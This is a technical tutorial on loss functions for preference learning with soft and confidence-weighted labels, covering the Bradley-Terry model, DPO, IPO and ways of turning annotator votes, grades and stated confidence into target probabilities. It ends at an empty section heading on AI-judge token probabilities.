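# Loss functions for preference learning with soft and confidence-weighted labels

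## Preference comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model and the standard loss

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and an annotator's judgement of which response is better. The annotator is a person or, often nowadays, another AI model, and a training set holds many thousands of comparisons. A loss function is a formula that turns each comparison into a number measuring how badly the model's current scores fit the judgement. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average of these numbers.

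The standard loss uses only which item in a pair was preferred, but annotators usually know more than that. One annotator may find the choice obvious while another hesitates, and several annotators may disagree about the same pair.

Suppose five people compare two answers to a question about getting a red wine stain out of a carpet. Response A lists three steps, and response B lists the same steps and explains the chemistry of each. Three people prefer A and two prefer B. If the developer labels the pair by majority vote, the training loss receives a 1 for A, the same as if all five had chosen it. If the developer uses the share of votes, the loss receives 0.6. The developer could also keep the 1 but give the comparison less weight, or account for the chance that some of the five may have clicked the wrong button. All of these methods are used in practice, and they produce different results.

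Close votes are common. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had volunteers compare machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Two volunteers agreed 65% of the time when the summaries came from systems of similar quality, and 87% of the time when one system was much worse. If opinion had split in the same proportion on every pair within each group, these rates would correspond to splits of roughly 77 to 23 and 93 to 7.

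### Scores, margins and the Bradley-Terry model

The model gives each response a score, which can be any real number. The margin d is the score of the first response minus the score of the second:

d = score(A) − score(B)

A margin is not yet a probability. The sigmoid function turns it into one by squeezing the whole number line into the interval between 0 and 1:

sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2.2 gives about 0.9 and a margin of −2.2 gives about 0.1. Since sigmoid(−d) equals 1 − sigmoid(d), swapping the two responses swaps their probabilities. The inverse of the sigmoid is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). For the five annotators, a probability of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2, so a model predicts their vote exactly if its margin on the carpet question is log(1.5), or about 0.41.

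Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the first response with probability sigmoid(d), where d is the first response's score minus the second's. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s. Chess ratings use it with a different scale. In its older form, each item has a positive strength and wins with probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert shows in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models after pretraining that writing each strength as e raised to a score gives the sigmoid form. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change this probability, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores.

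The assumption implies that margins add up. If A leads B by 0.41 and B leads C by 0.41, then A must lead C by 0.82 and win about 69% of the time. Human preferences sometimes form cycles instead, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because a different quality decides each comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists such cycles among the model's failures, along with differences between annotators. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, "not a law of nature", and it seems right to treat everything derived from it as an approximation too.

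Where the probabilities come from matters for interpreting a split vote. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains them in terms from economics. A person perceives each response's true utility plus some random noise, and picks whichever response seems better at that moment. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of picking A is exactly sigmoid(d). Normally distributed noise would give a slightly different curve, the probit model, as *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) notes.

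The noise can also vary between prompts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise scale, and the preference probability becomes the sigmoid of the utility difference divided by that scale. Doubling both the difference and the scale leaves the probability unchanged. So we can't tell from a three-to-two vote alone whether A and B are nearly equal in quality, or A is clearly better but the question is hard to judge.

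A label of 0.6 from five votes does not show whether each person wavers or whether people want different things. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the preference probability as an average over people and treat each recorded label as a random draw with that probability. On this reading, 0.6 is an estimate of a population share, and a rough one because it rests on five votes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of tastes in a population, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Fitting a single score to everyone's choices therefore settles conflicts between groups without anyone having decided how, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likens the score to a hidden social welfare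 function.

### The hard-label loss

A hard label names one winner. Call the winner the first response, so that d is the winner's score minus the loser's. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of the recorded judgement is sigmoid(d). If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, one for each comparison. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum, and flipping the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Each comparison then contributes

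loss = −log sigmoid(d) = log(1 + e^(−d))

Both forms appear in the literature, and they are the same function, which is the ordinary logistic regression loss with the margin as the input. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones as the dataset grows.

The gradient shows what the loss does during training. Differentiating with respect to the margin gives −(1 − sigmoid(d)), and since training moves against the gradient, each step pushes the margin up with strength

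gradient multiplier = 1 − sigmoid(d)

For each comparison, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the reward difference equals the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. It is close to 1 when the model badly misjudges the comparison and close to 0 when the model already predicts it correctly with confidence.

| Margin d | Predicted probability of the recorded winner | Loss | Gradient multiplier |
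|---|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The multiplier shrinks as the margin d grows but never reaches zero. The loss on a single comparison therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and it has no minimum at any finite margin. With small gradient steps on the margin itself, d grows without limit but more and more slowly, roughly like the logarithm of the training time.

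This is plainly wrong for the carpet question. If the developer records A as the winner, training pushes the model's probability for A past 0.6 and towards certainty, although two of the five people disagreed. Had the developer asked only one of the five, picked at random, the label would have been B in two cases out of five, and training would have pushed just as hard towards B. Opposing labels on the same pair would limit the margin, but preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, as Khorasani and colleagues point out. In practice, the margin is limited indirectly, because the same parameters score every response, so training on one comparison affects others, and because developers stop training early.

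### The same loss in a reward model and in DPO

So far the score could have come from anywhere. Two kinds of model supply it.

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. According to Lambert, developers usually build one by adding a small linear layer to a language model. This layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into the score. The margin is the difference between two scores. Developers typically train the reward model for a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting, and then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. In that stage, a language model called the policy generates responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage.

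Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective that the reinforcement learning stage already had:

maximise: average reward − beta × KL(policy, reference)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. The positive number beta sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by beta and flipping the sign turns the objective into another KL divergence, this time between the policy and a reweighted version of the reference model, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, so the best policy is the reweighted reference itself:

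policy(y) = reference(y) × e^(reward(y) / beta) / Z

Here y is a response, and Z is the normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and nobody can compute it for a real language model. Solving for the reward gives

reward(y) = beta × log(policy(y) / reference(y)) + beta × log Z

Z depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term is the same for both and drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a margin that a developer can compute from four log-probabilities:

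d = beta × [log(policy(A) / reference(A)) − log(policy(B) / reference(B))]

Putting this margin into −log sigmoid(d) gives the DPO loss. The quantity beta × log(policy(y) / reference(y)) is the implicit reward of a response, and it replaces the reward model's scalar. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this replacement loses no generality, because any reward function can take this form after a shift that depends only on the prompt, and such a shift affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

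The gradient raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with strength beta × (1 − sigmoid(d)). (The paper's appendix has the wrong sign inside the sigmoid; the main text is correct.) If training starts from the reference model, every margin is 0 at first, so every comparison has the same multiplier, 1 − sigmoid(d) = 0.5. The loss constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios, so both responses can become less likely.

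Beta determines how much the policy must change from the reference model to predict a given preference. To predict 0.6 for the carpet question, the margin must be 0.41. With beta at 0.1, the default in the original experiments, the policy has to raise the odds of A against B to about 58 times what they were in the reference model. With beta at 0.5, which the same researchers used for summarization, a factor of 2.25 is enough. A smaller beta therefore lets the policy move further from the reference. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert warns that a small beta can lead to over-optimization.

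The KL penalty does not stop the loss from pushing reward gaps towards infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a response that people always prefer to the alternative. The Bradley-Terry model can fit this preference only with an infinite reward gap, and the best policy then gives the alternative a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta. Small samples can produce the same effect, because a response that 80% of people prefer will win three votes out of three about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suspect that explicit reward models are less affected in practice, because they tend to underfit and so never reach the extreme scores.

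### Where extra information can enter

The loss −log sigmoid(d) leaves four openings for what the annotators know beyond the winner's name.

- The target. The hard label amounts to a target probability of 1. A developer can replace it with 0.6, the share of votes for A, and use the cross-entropy between that target and sigmoid(d).
- A weight outside the loss. The developer keeps A as the winner and multiplies the whole loss by a number that reflects confidence, say 0.2, the lead of three votes over two as a share of five.
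- The argument of the sigmoid. The developer changes d before the sigmoid acts on it. Meta's Llama 2, in Lambert's description, subtracted a term that grew with the strength of the preference. If the winner's rating was 5 and the loser's 2, the term would be 3, and the winner's score had to lead by more than 3 before the sigmoid passed one half.
- A model of label errors. The developer assumes that each recorded winner has some chance of being the opposite of what the annotator really preferred, and derives a loss that allows for such flips. The two votes for B might then be slips by people who in fact liked A better, whereas a target of 0.6 takes them at face value.

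## The expected loss when a label is a probability

A developer can use 0.6 instead of 1 as the label for the carpet question without a new loss function, by treating the annotator's answer as random and averaging the hard-label loss over the possible answers.

### From one vote to an average

The averaging only works if the order of the two responses does not depend on which one the annotator picks. The hard-label loss put the winner first, so its label was always 1. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fixes the order independently of the label, for example by computing a number (a hash) from the text of each response and sorting by it. If A is the first response and B is the second, Y is 1 when the annotator picks A and 0 when the annotator picks B. Y is then a Bernoulli variable that equals 1 with probability t.

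The hard-label loss now has two cases:

if Y = 1: loss = −log sigmoid(d)

if Y = 0: loss = −log sigmoid(−d) = −log(1 − sigmoid(d))

The second case is the same formula with the responses swapped, which flips the sign of the margin. One expression covers both:

loss = −Y log sigmoid(d) − (1 − Y) log(1 − sigmoid(d))

The margin comes from the model and does not depend on Y. Taking the average therefore only replaces Y with its mean, which is t:

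soft-target loss = −t log sigmoid(d) − (1 − t) log(1 − sigmoid(d))

This is the cross-entropy between t and sigmoid(d). For a reward model, d is the difference between two scalar scores:

−t log sigmoid(score(A) − score(B)) − (1 − t) log sigmoid(score(B) − score(A))

For DPO, write a for log(policy(A) / reference(A)) and b for log(policy(B) / reference(B)). The loss becomes

−t log sigmoid(beta × (a − b)) − (1 − t) log sigmoid(beta × (b − a))

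*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the reward-model form to train a reward function on people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Each comparison was labelled with a distribution over the two clips. A clear choice put all the weight on one clip, and a verdict of "equally good" put half on each, so t could be 0, 0.5 or 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sets t to the fraction of annotators who prefer the first response, which allows values in between. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) writes out the DPO form and calls it conservative DPO, a name also used for the special case in which every comparison has the same smoothed target.

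### Why the loss does not reach zero

The soft-target loss has a floor, which appears on adding and subtracting the entropy of the target. Entropy measures how unpredictable a single vote is:

H(t) = −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t)

What remains after taking H(t) out of the loss is the KL divergence from t to the prediction:

KL = t log(t / sigmoid(d)) + (1 − t) log((1 − t) / (1 − sigmoid(d)))

soft-target loss = H(t) + KL

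The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) also splits the reward-model loss into a KL term and an entropy term. Training can change only the KL term, which reaches zero when sigmoid(d) equals t. The entropy depends only on the annotators, and is zero for a hard label, 0.500 for a target of 0.8 and 0.673 for a target of 0.6. A model that predicts the carpet vote's probability exactly still has an expected loss of 0.673, because nobody can know how the next person will vote. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) describes the expected loss as "essentially" a KL distance. The two differ only by the entropy, which is constant during training.

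The floor makes loss curves easy to misread. At a margin of 0, the loss is log 2, about 0.693, whatever the target. Training can reduce this by at most 0.693 for a hard label, 0.193 for a target of 0.8, and only 0.020 for a target of 0.6. A flat curve on a dataset full of close votes may mean the model has learned nothing, or that it started close to the right answer. Subtracting the average entropy of the targets from the loss helps distinguish these cases.

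KL divergence is not symmetric, and the soft-target loss puts the target first. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), which argues for training classifiers on the full spread of annotators' answers, defends this direction by pointing out that the loss grows without limit when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that some annotators chose. For a single comparison with a free margin, either divergence is zero only when prediction and target agree, so the paper is wrong that the reverse direction would collapse the prediction onto a single answer. The direction matters when several comparisons with different targets share one margin, because the soft-target loss then fits the average of the target probabilities, while the reverse would fit the average of their log-odds.

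### The gradient and the finite optimum

A vote for A contributes the hard-label derivative, −(1 − sigmoid(d)), and a vote for B contributes sigmoid(d). Weighting them by t and 1 − t gives

derivative = −t × (1 − sigmoid(d)) + (1 − t) × sigmoid(d) = sigmoid(d) − t

Training moves against the derivative, so

gradient multiplier = t − sigmoid(d)

When t = 1, this is the hard-label multiplier. When t is below 1, the multiplier changes sign once the model's probability for A exceeds t, and training then pushes the margin back down. At a margin of 0, where DPO training usually starts, the multiplier is 0.5 for a hard label, 0.3 for t = 0.8 and 0.1 for t = 0.6.

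Differentiating once more gives

second derivative = sigmoid(d) × (1 − sigmoid(d))

The target has dropped out, and the expression is positive everywhere. As a function of the margin, the loss is therefore a single valley, although it is not convex in the parameters of a neural network. The bottom lies where the multiplier is zero, that is, where sigmoid(d) = t:

d = log(t / (1 − t))

For t = 0.6 this is the familiar 0.41, and for t = 0.8 it is log(4), or 1.39.

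| Margin d | sigmoid(d) | Loss, t = 0.6 | Multiplier, t = 0.6 | Loss, t = 0.8 | Multiplier, t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 0.10 | 1.424 | 0.50 | 1.863 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.30 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.592 | 0.20 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.778 | −0.20 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.984 | −0.30 | 0.545 | −0.10 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 1.848 | −0.39 | 0.929 | −0.19 |

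At the minimum, the second derivative of the expected loss is t(1 − t), which is 0.24 for a target of 0.6 but only about 0.01 for a target of 0.99. The loss is therefore nearly flat around the optimum when the target is extreme, and that optimum is also far from zero. With t = 0.99, margins of 4 and 5 both give a loss within 0.003 of the minimum, so the data provide little basis for choosing between them.

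At the DPO optimum, the policy's odds of A against B are (t / (1 − t))^(1/beta) times the reference model's. With beta at 0.1, this factor is about a million for a target of 0.8 and 58 for a target of 0.6. With beta at 0.5, the factor for 0.8 is 16. A factor of a million is a shift of about 14 in log-odds, and small changes to each token can add up to that across responses of a few hundred tokens.

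A model that can reach the minimum loss on any one comparison may not be able to reach it on all of them at once. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the log-odds of a preference probability the preference score, and treats Bradley-Terry as the special case in which this score is a difference of two rewards. Preference cycles do not fit this form. Suppose each response in a cycle of three beats the next with 60% of the votes. The loss on each comparison alone is lowest at a margin of 0.41, but differences of rewards around a cycle must add up to zero. The best compromise is a margin of 0 on all three, which gives a loss of 0.693 on each instead of 0.673. The model then predicts 50% for every comparison, even though the 60% targets are accurate.

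### Softening as a charge on the margin

There is a shorter way to write the loss. Since sigmoid(−d) = e^(−d) × sigmoid(d), the loss for a vote against A is the loss for a vote in favour plus the margin itself:

−log(1 − sigmoid(d)) = −log sigmoid(d) + d

Substituting this into the soft-target loss, the two logarithms merge:

soft-target loss = −t log sigmoid(d) + (1 − t) × (−log sigmoid(d) + d)

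= −log sigmoid(d) + (1 − t) × d

The loss for a soft target t is thus the hard-label loss plus a penalty of 1 − t per unit of margin. The penalty is 0.4 per unit for the carpet question and 0.2 for a target of 0.8. A small increase in the margin d reduces the hard-label loss at a rate of 1 − sigmoid(d). This rate shrinks as the margin grows, while the penalty per unit stays the same. Training raises the margin until the two are equal, at sigmoid(d) = t. Any penalty above zero keeps the optimal margin from growing without limit. With t = 0.999, the penalty is 0.001 per unit and the margin stops at 6.9.

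When the margin is negative, softening the label lowers the loss, which reduces the penalty for confidently preferring the less popular response. For example, when the model gives A a probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.30 under a hard label and 1.42 under a target of 0.6.

In DPO, the extra term is (1 − t) × beta × (a − b), so a developer with a working hard-label loss can implement soft targets by adding it. The identity above is exact for two responses and one margin, and a looser version holds for classifiers with many classes. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) proves that label smoothing, which mixes each hard label with a uniform distribution, acts approximately like a linear penalty on the gaps between the largest logit and the others. Logits are a classifier's raw scores before they become probabilities.

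### Averaged votes and single votes

A developer could also keep the five carpet votes as five rows in the dataset, three with A as the winner and two with B. The average of their hard-label losses equals the soft-target loss with t = 0.6 at every margin, so it is majority voting, rather than the use of hard labels, that discards how the votes split. However, the five rows give this pair five times the weight of a pair with a single vote, whereas one row with a soft target counts once.

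If each training step instead uses one vote drawn at random, the gradient multiplier is Y − sigmoid(d). Its mean is t − sigmoid(d), as before. Its variance is that of a biased coin:

variance = t(1 − t)

The gradient's variance does not depend on the margin, so the noise persists even at the optimum. There, a vote for A on the carpet question pushes the margin up with strength 0.4 and a vote for B pushes it down with strength 0.6, and the two cancel only on average. At the start of training the average push is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so a single vote on a close question is mostly noise. Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which pulling each sampled label towards one half reduces the variance but biases the gradient, unless t is itself one half.

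The closest test of whether the extra noise does any harm comes from image classification, not preference learning. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human judgements on 10,000 small photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of object. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 51 judgements per image. The researchers compared training on the full distribution of judgements with training on labels sampled from it, and for several networks the two methods fitted human answers about equally well.

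In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch on 8,000 of the images and evaluated it on the other 2,000. In one version, they used soft labels. In a second, they drew a new label for each image at the start of every pass through the data, with probabilities equal to the vote shares. In a third, which they call multipass, they cycled through the recorded votes in a shuffled order. Their main measure was the cross-entropy between the full human distribution and the network's predictions, where lower is better.

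With all the votes available, soft labels scored 0.510 and sampled labels 0.505, averaged over ten runs. The difference is well within the noise, as the equal expected objectives would suggest. Majority labels scored 0.728. In a control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the vote distributions among the images before sampling, which preserved the overall amount of disagreement but broke the link between each image and its votes. Accuracy fell from 87% to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

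They then simulated scarcer annotation by drawing between 5 and 50 votes per image:

| Votes per image | Soft labels | Sampled labels | Multipass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Single votes did better than soft labels at every vote count, and their advantage was larger on images whose few votes misrepresented the full distribution. But the evidence is weak, because each figure comes from five runs and no single difference is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The soft-label score also got worse between 25 and 50 votes, which extra information should not cause, so variation between runs is probably about as large as the effect.

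The cause is unclear too. Networks trained on single votes ended in flatter regions of the loss, with less than half the maximum curvature. But multipass reached equally flat regions without any random sampling during training, so random sampling alone cannot explain the difference.

They also found that the network's score worsened from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 when it kept the same sampled label for 5, 10 or 50 passes before drawing a new one. A reward model that sees each comparison once has little opportunity to memorise an unlucky vote this way. But it also never gets a second draw on the same pair, so any averaging has to happen across similar comparisons.

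### The same expectation under a squared loss

The log-odds optimum comes from the logistic loss, and a different base loss gives a different optimum from the same votes. Identity preference optimization, or IPO, is the alternative to DPO that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed to avoid infinite margins. Let h be the DPO margin divided by beta, which is a − b in the notation above. For a recorded winner, IPO minimises the squared distance between h and 1/(2 beta). A vote for B flips the sign of the goal, so the expected loss is

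t × (h − 1/(2 beta))² + (1 − t) × (h + 1/(2 beta))²

Expanding the squares and collecting terms gives

(h − (2t − 1)/(2 beta))² + t(1 − t)/beta²

The second term is again a floor that training cannot lower. The first is zero at

h = (2t − 1)/(2 beta)

which is the target that *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gives for IPO with soft labels. Multiplying by beta turns it into a margin of t − 1/2, so even a unanimous vote asks for no more than 0.5. The last two columns below show what this means for the policy when beta is 0.1.

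| Target t | Best margin, logistic loss | Best margin, IPO | Change in odds, DPO | Change in odds, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.1 | ×58 | ×2.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.3 | ×1,000,000 | ×20 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.5 | infinite | ×148 |

A developer who trains with IPO and then reads the sigmoid of the margin as a preference probability will get the wrong number. For example, when the margin is 0.1 and the preference probability is 0.6, the sigmoid gives 0.52.

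The square itself does not cause this, because squaring an error in probability has a different effect from squaring an error in the margin. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models together so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of annotators who do. They penalize the squared difference between the two shares, which is smallest when the shares are equal. Cross-entropy, which they name as a possible substitute, has the same optimum.

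### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that t is the true probability that a vote goes to A and that votes are independent given the pair.

In practice t is an estimate. The soft-target loss is linear in t, so the estimate only has to be right on average to give the right expected loss. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) calls this condition "wisdom of the crowd" and uses it to justify graded labels between a win and a loss. It also proves that graded labels give a lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit pure noise, than binary labels do. But an estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong for a particular pair. For example, if a small sample happens to be unanimous, it can set the target to 1, and the loss then has no finite optimum.

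When annotators disagree persistently, t is a property of the group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that minimising cross-entropy fits the mixture of the user groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) likewise averages the annotators' Bradley-Terry probabilities into a pooled one. The pooled margin differs from the average of the individual margins. Suppose half of the annotators have a margin of 0 and choose A 50% of the time, while the other half have a margin of 4.6 and choose A 99% of the time. The pooled probability is 0.745, and its log-odds are 1.07, less than half the average margin of 2.3. The fitted score predicts how the group will vote but understates the average strength of its members' preferences.

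The expected loss does not depend on the votes being independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are correlated. Independence does matter when multiplying the probabilities of the votes into a likelihood, and when judging how precise a vote share is. The share among n independent votes has a variance of t(1 − t)/n. If the five annotators discuss the carpet question before voting, or if all five votes come from the same AI judge, the votes will tend to agree more than t alone implies. If every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.5, five votes estimate t only as precisely as 1.7 independent votes would.

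## Turning votes, ratings and stated confidence into target probabilities

Developers can't observe the target probability t directly, so they have to estimate it from annotations, which may be a few votes, a phrase such as "slightly better", a percentage, or the output of an AI judge.

### Vote shares

If k of n annotators prefer the first response, the simplest estimate is

t = k / n

For the carpet question, the share of votes gives a target of 0.6. But three votes out of three would give a target of 1 and an infinite margin, even though three votes are weak evidence.

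A prior fixes this. Before looking at the votes, the developer describes t with a Beta(c, c) distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and is symmetric around one half. After k votes for A out of n, Bayes' rule turns it into Beta(k + c, n − k + c), whose mean is

t = (k + c) / (n + 2c)

The Beta(c, c) prior acts like c extra votes for each response. With c = 1 the prior is uniform, and three votes out of three give a target of 4/5 and a margin of log 4, or 1.39. The carpet vote, three out of five, gives a target of 4/7 and a margin of 0.29, compared with 0.41 without the prior. Using the posterior mean as the target gives the same expected loss as averaging over the whole posterior, because the soft-target loss is linear in the target t.

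*VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) applies this rule to the vote counts of Reddit comments. With c = 1, a count of 101 to 9 becomes 0.91, 14 to 9 becomes 0.60, and 15 to 14 becomes 0.52. Ordinary DPO would treat all three as certain wins. The prior has to be symmetric here because the order of the responses is arbitrary. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) allows an asymmetric prior, Beta(2, 1), because its prior is over the chance that a worker answers correctly, and a developer may well know that workers do better than guessing.

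For a small unanimous panel, the prior matters about as much as the votes. The target margin after n unanimous votes is log((n + c) / c), where c is the prior pseudo-count added to each option, so three votes give a margin of 1.95 with c = 0.5 and 0.92 with c = 2.

The prior also biases the targets towards 0.5. Suppose a dataset holds many similar comparisons, each with three votes and a true share of 0.8. The raw shares average 0.8, but with c = 1 the smoothed targets average (3 × 0.8 + 1) / 5, or 0.68. A reward model that cannot distinguish these comparisons will learn a margin of 0.75 instead of 1.39. Smoothing therefore helps when a model memorises individual pairs, but it biases the margin when the model averages across them. If every comparison has a single vote, c = 1 gives every recorded winner a target of 2/3, which is equivalent to conservative DPO with epsilon at one third.

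Cho and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on the Reddit data and had GPT-4-Turbo compare its answers with those of the model before preference training. On Reddit prompts, hard-label DPO won 42.1% of the time, conservative DPO with epsilon at 0.3 won 48.4%, and vote-based targets won 51.8%. On a separate set of general instructions, the figures were 32.7%, 52.1% and 55.4%. Most of the gain came from softening the labels at all. Each figure has an uncertainty of about two points, so the evidence that the vote counts helped further is weak. With the smaller Pythia 2.8B, vote-based targets beat hard labels by about a point or less, and conservative DPO did worse than both.

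Reddit votes are also an odd fit for the formula. Each comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes plus one, and readers vote on each comment separately, so scores of 101 and 9 do not mean that 110 people compared the two comments. An early comment can also collect more votes because more people see it.

### Graded answers

Many annotation forms offer more than two answers. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the comparisons with the other two. The paper proposes keeping every grade and writing its numerical meaning into the instructions, so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the first response:

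| Answer about the first response | t | Target margin |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 1 | infinite |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Same | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slightly worse | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| Worse | 0 | minus infinity |

These numbers are valid targets under the wisdom-of-the-crowd condition, which requires the average label for each pair to equal the true preference probability t. Suppose 80% of people prefer A and the form offers "better", "same" and "worse". If 60% of annotators answer "better" and 40% answer "same", the average label is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the condition holds. With only two possible answers, the condition reduces to the usual assumption that each label favors A with probability t.

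The paper illustrates the idea with a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average came within a pound. But averaging removes only errors that differ between people. Suppose B is a copy of A with one spelling mistake. Nearly everyone would prefer A but call it only slightly better, so the labels would average about 0.75 even though the share of people who prefer A is close to 1. The proposed instructions would help, but they ask annotators to estimate other people's opinions as well as give their own.

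The paper's experiments avoid the difficulty by simulating the annotators. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied a preference probability for each pair, and the researchers drew graded labels that satisfied the condition exactly. They then trained two small reward models, five times for each kind of label, and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with an agreed better answer:

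| Labels | Llama, 1B | Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Adding a "same" option gave most of the benefit. On held-out data of the same kind as the training set, all the differences were below one point. The results show how much grades help when they are unbiased, but don't establish whether people's grades are.

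In a second experiment, they varied the share of ties among 32,768 comparisons. Llama's RewardBench accuracy was 76.6% with no ties, 76.7% with a quarter, 75.5% with half and 77.5% with three quarters, so there was no clear trend. The cross-entropy against the large model's probabilities changed far more, falling from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma when a quarter of the comparisons were ties. An average loss of 6.48 requires very large margins, so ties seem to have helped mainly by keeping the margins moderate. Training on ties alone does not work, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

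### Stated confidence

An annotator can also report a confidence c, the probability that the chosen response is the better one. The conversion is

t = c if the annotator chose A

t = 1 − c if the annotator chose B

Someone who picks B with 70% confidence gives a target of 0.3. The formula assumes that c runs from 0.5, a pure guess, to 1. If the form uses a slider q that runs from 0 ("guessing") to 1 ("certain"), the developer must first convert it with c = (1 + q) / 2. Otherwise a hesitant vote for A, with q at 0.2, would count as a fairly strong vote for B.

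The confidence percentages people state may not match how often they are right. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite cognitive science research that found people are poorly calibrated when they give numerical estimates. The same research found pronounced overconfidence when people had to give numerical ranges, but little general overconfidence on questions with two choices. The problem may therefore be milder for preference comparisons, which are two-choice questions.

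A developer can check by taking the comparisons on which annotators reported 90% and showing them to new annotators. If only 75% of the new votes agree, 0.9 should become 0.75. A correction with one parameter does this across the whole scale:

corrected t = sigmoid(a × log(t / (1 − t)))

In this example *a* is 0.5, which also changes a probability of 0.99 to 0.91 and leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. The developer fits *a* by minimising the soft-target loss on the new votes.

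Pavlovic and colleagues asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit in an image, rather than give percentages. They counted each "unsure" as either half a "yes" or a full one, then rescaled each person's answers to add up to 1. In a comparison of A and B, "yes" to A and "unsure" to B would give A a target of 2/3 with the half weight. The choice of weight made little difference. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, a small network called LeNet reached 73.7% accuracy with the half weight and 74.7% with the full weight, compared with 69.8% with majority labels.

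### Token probabilities from an AI judge

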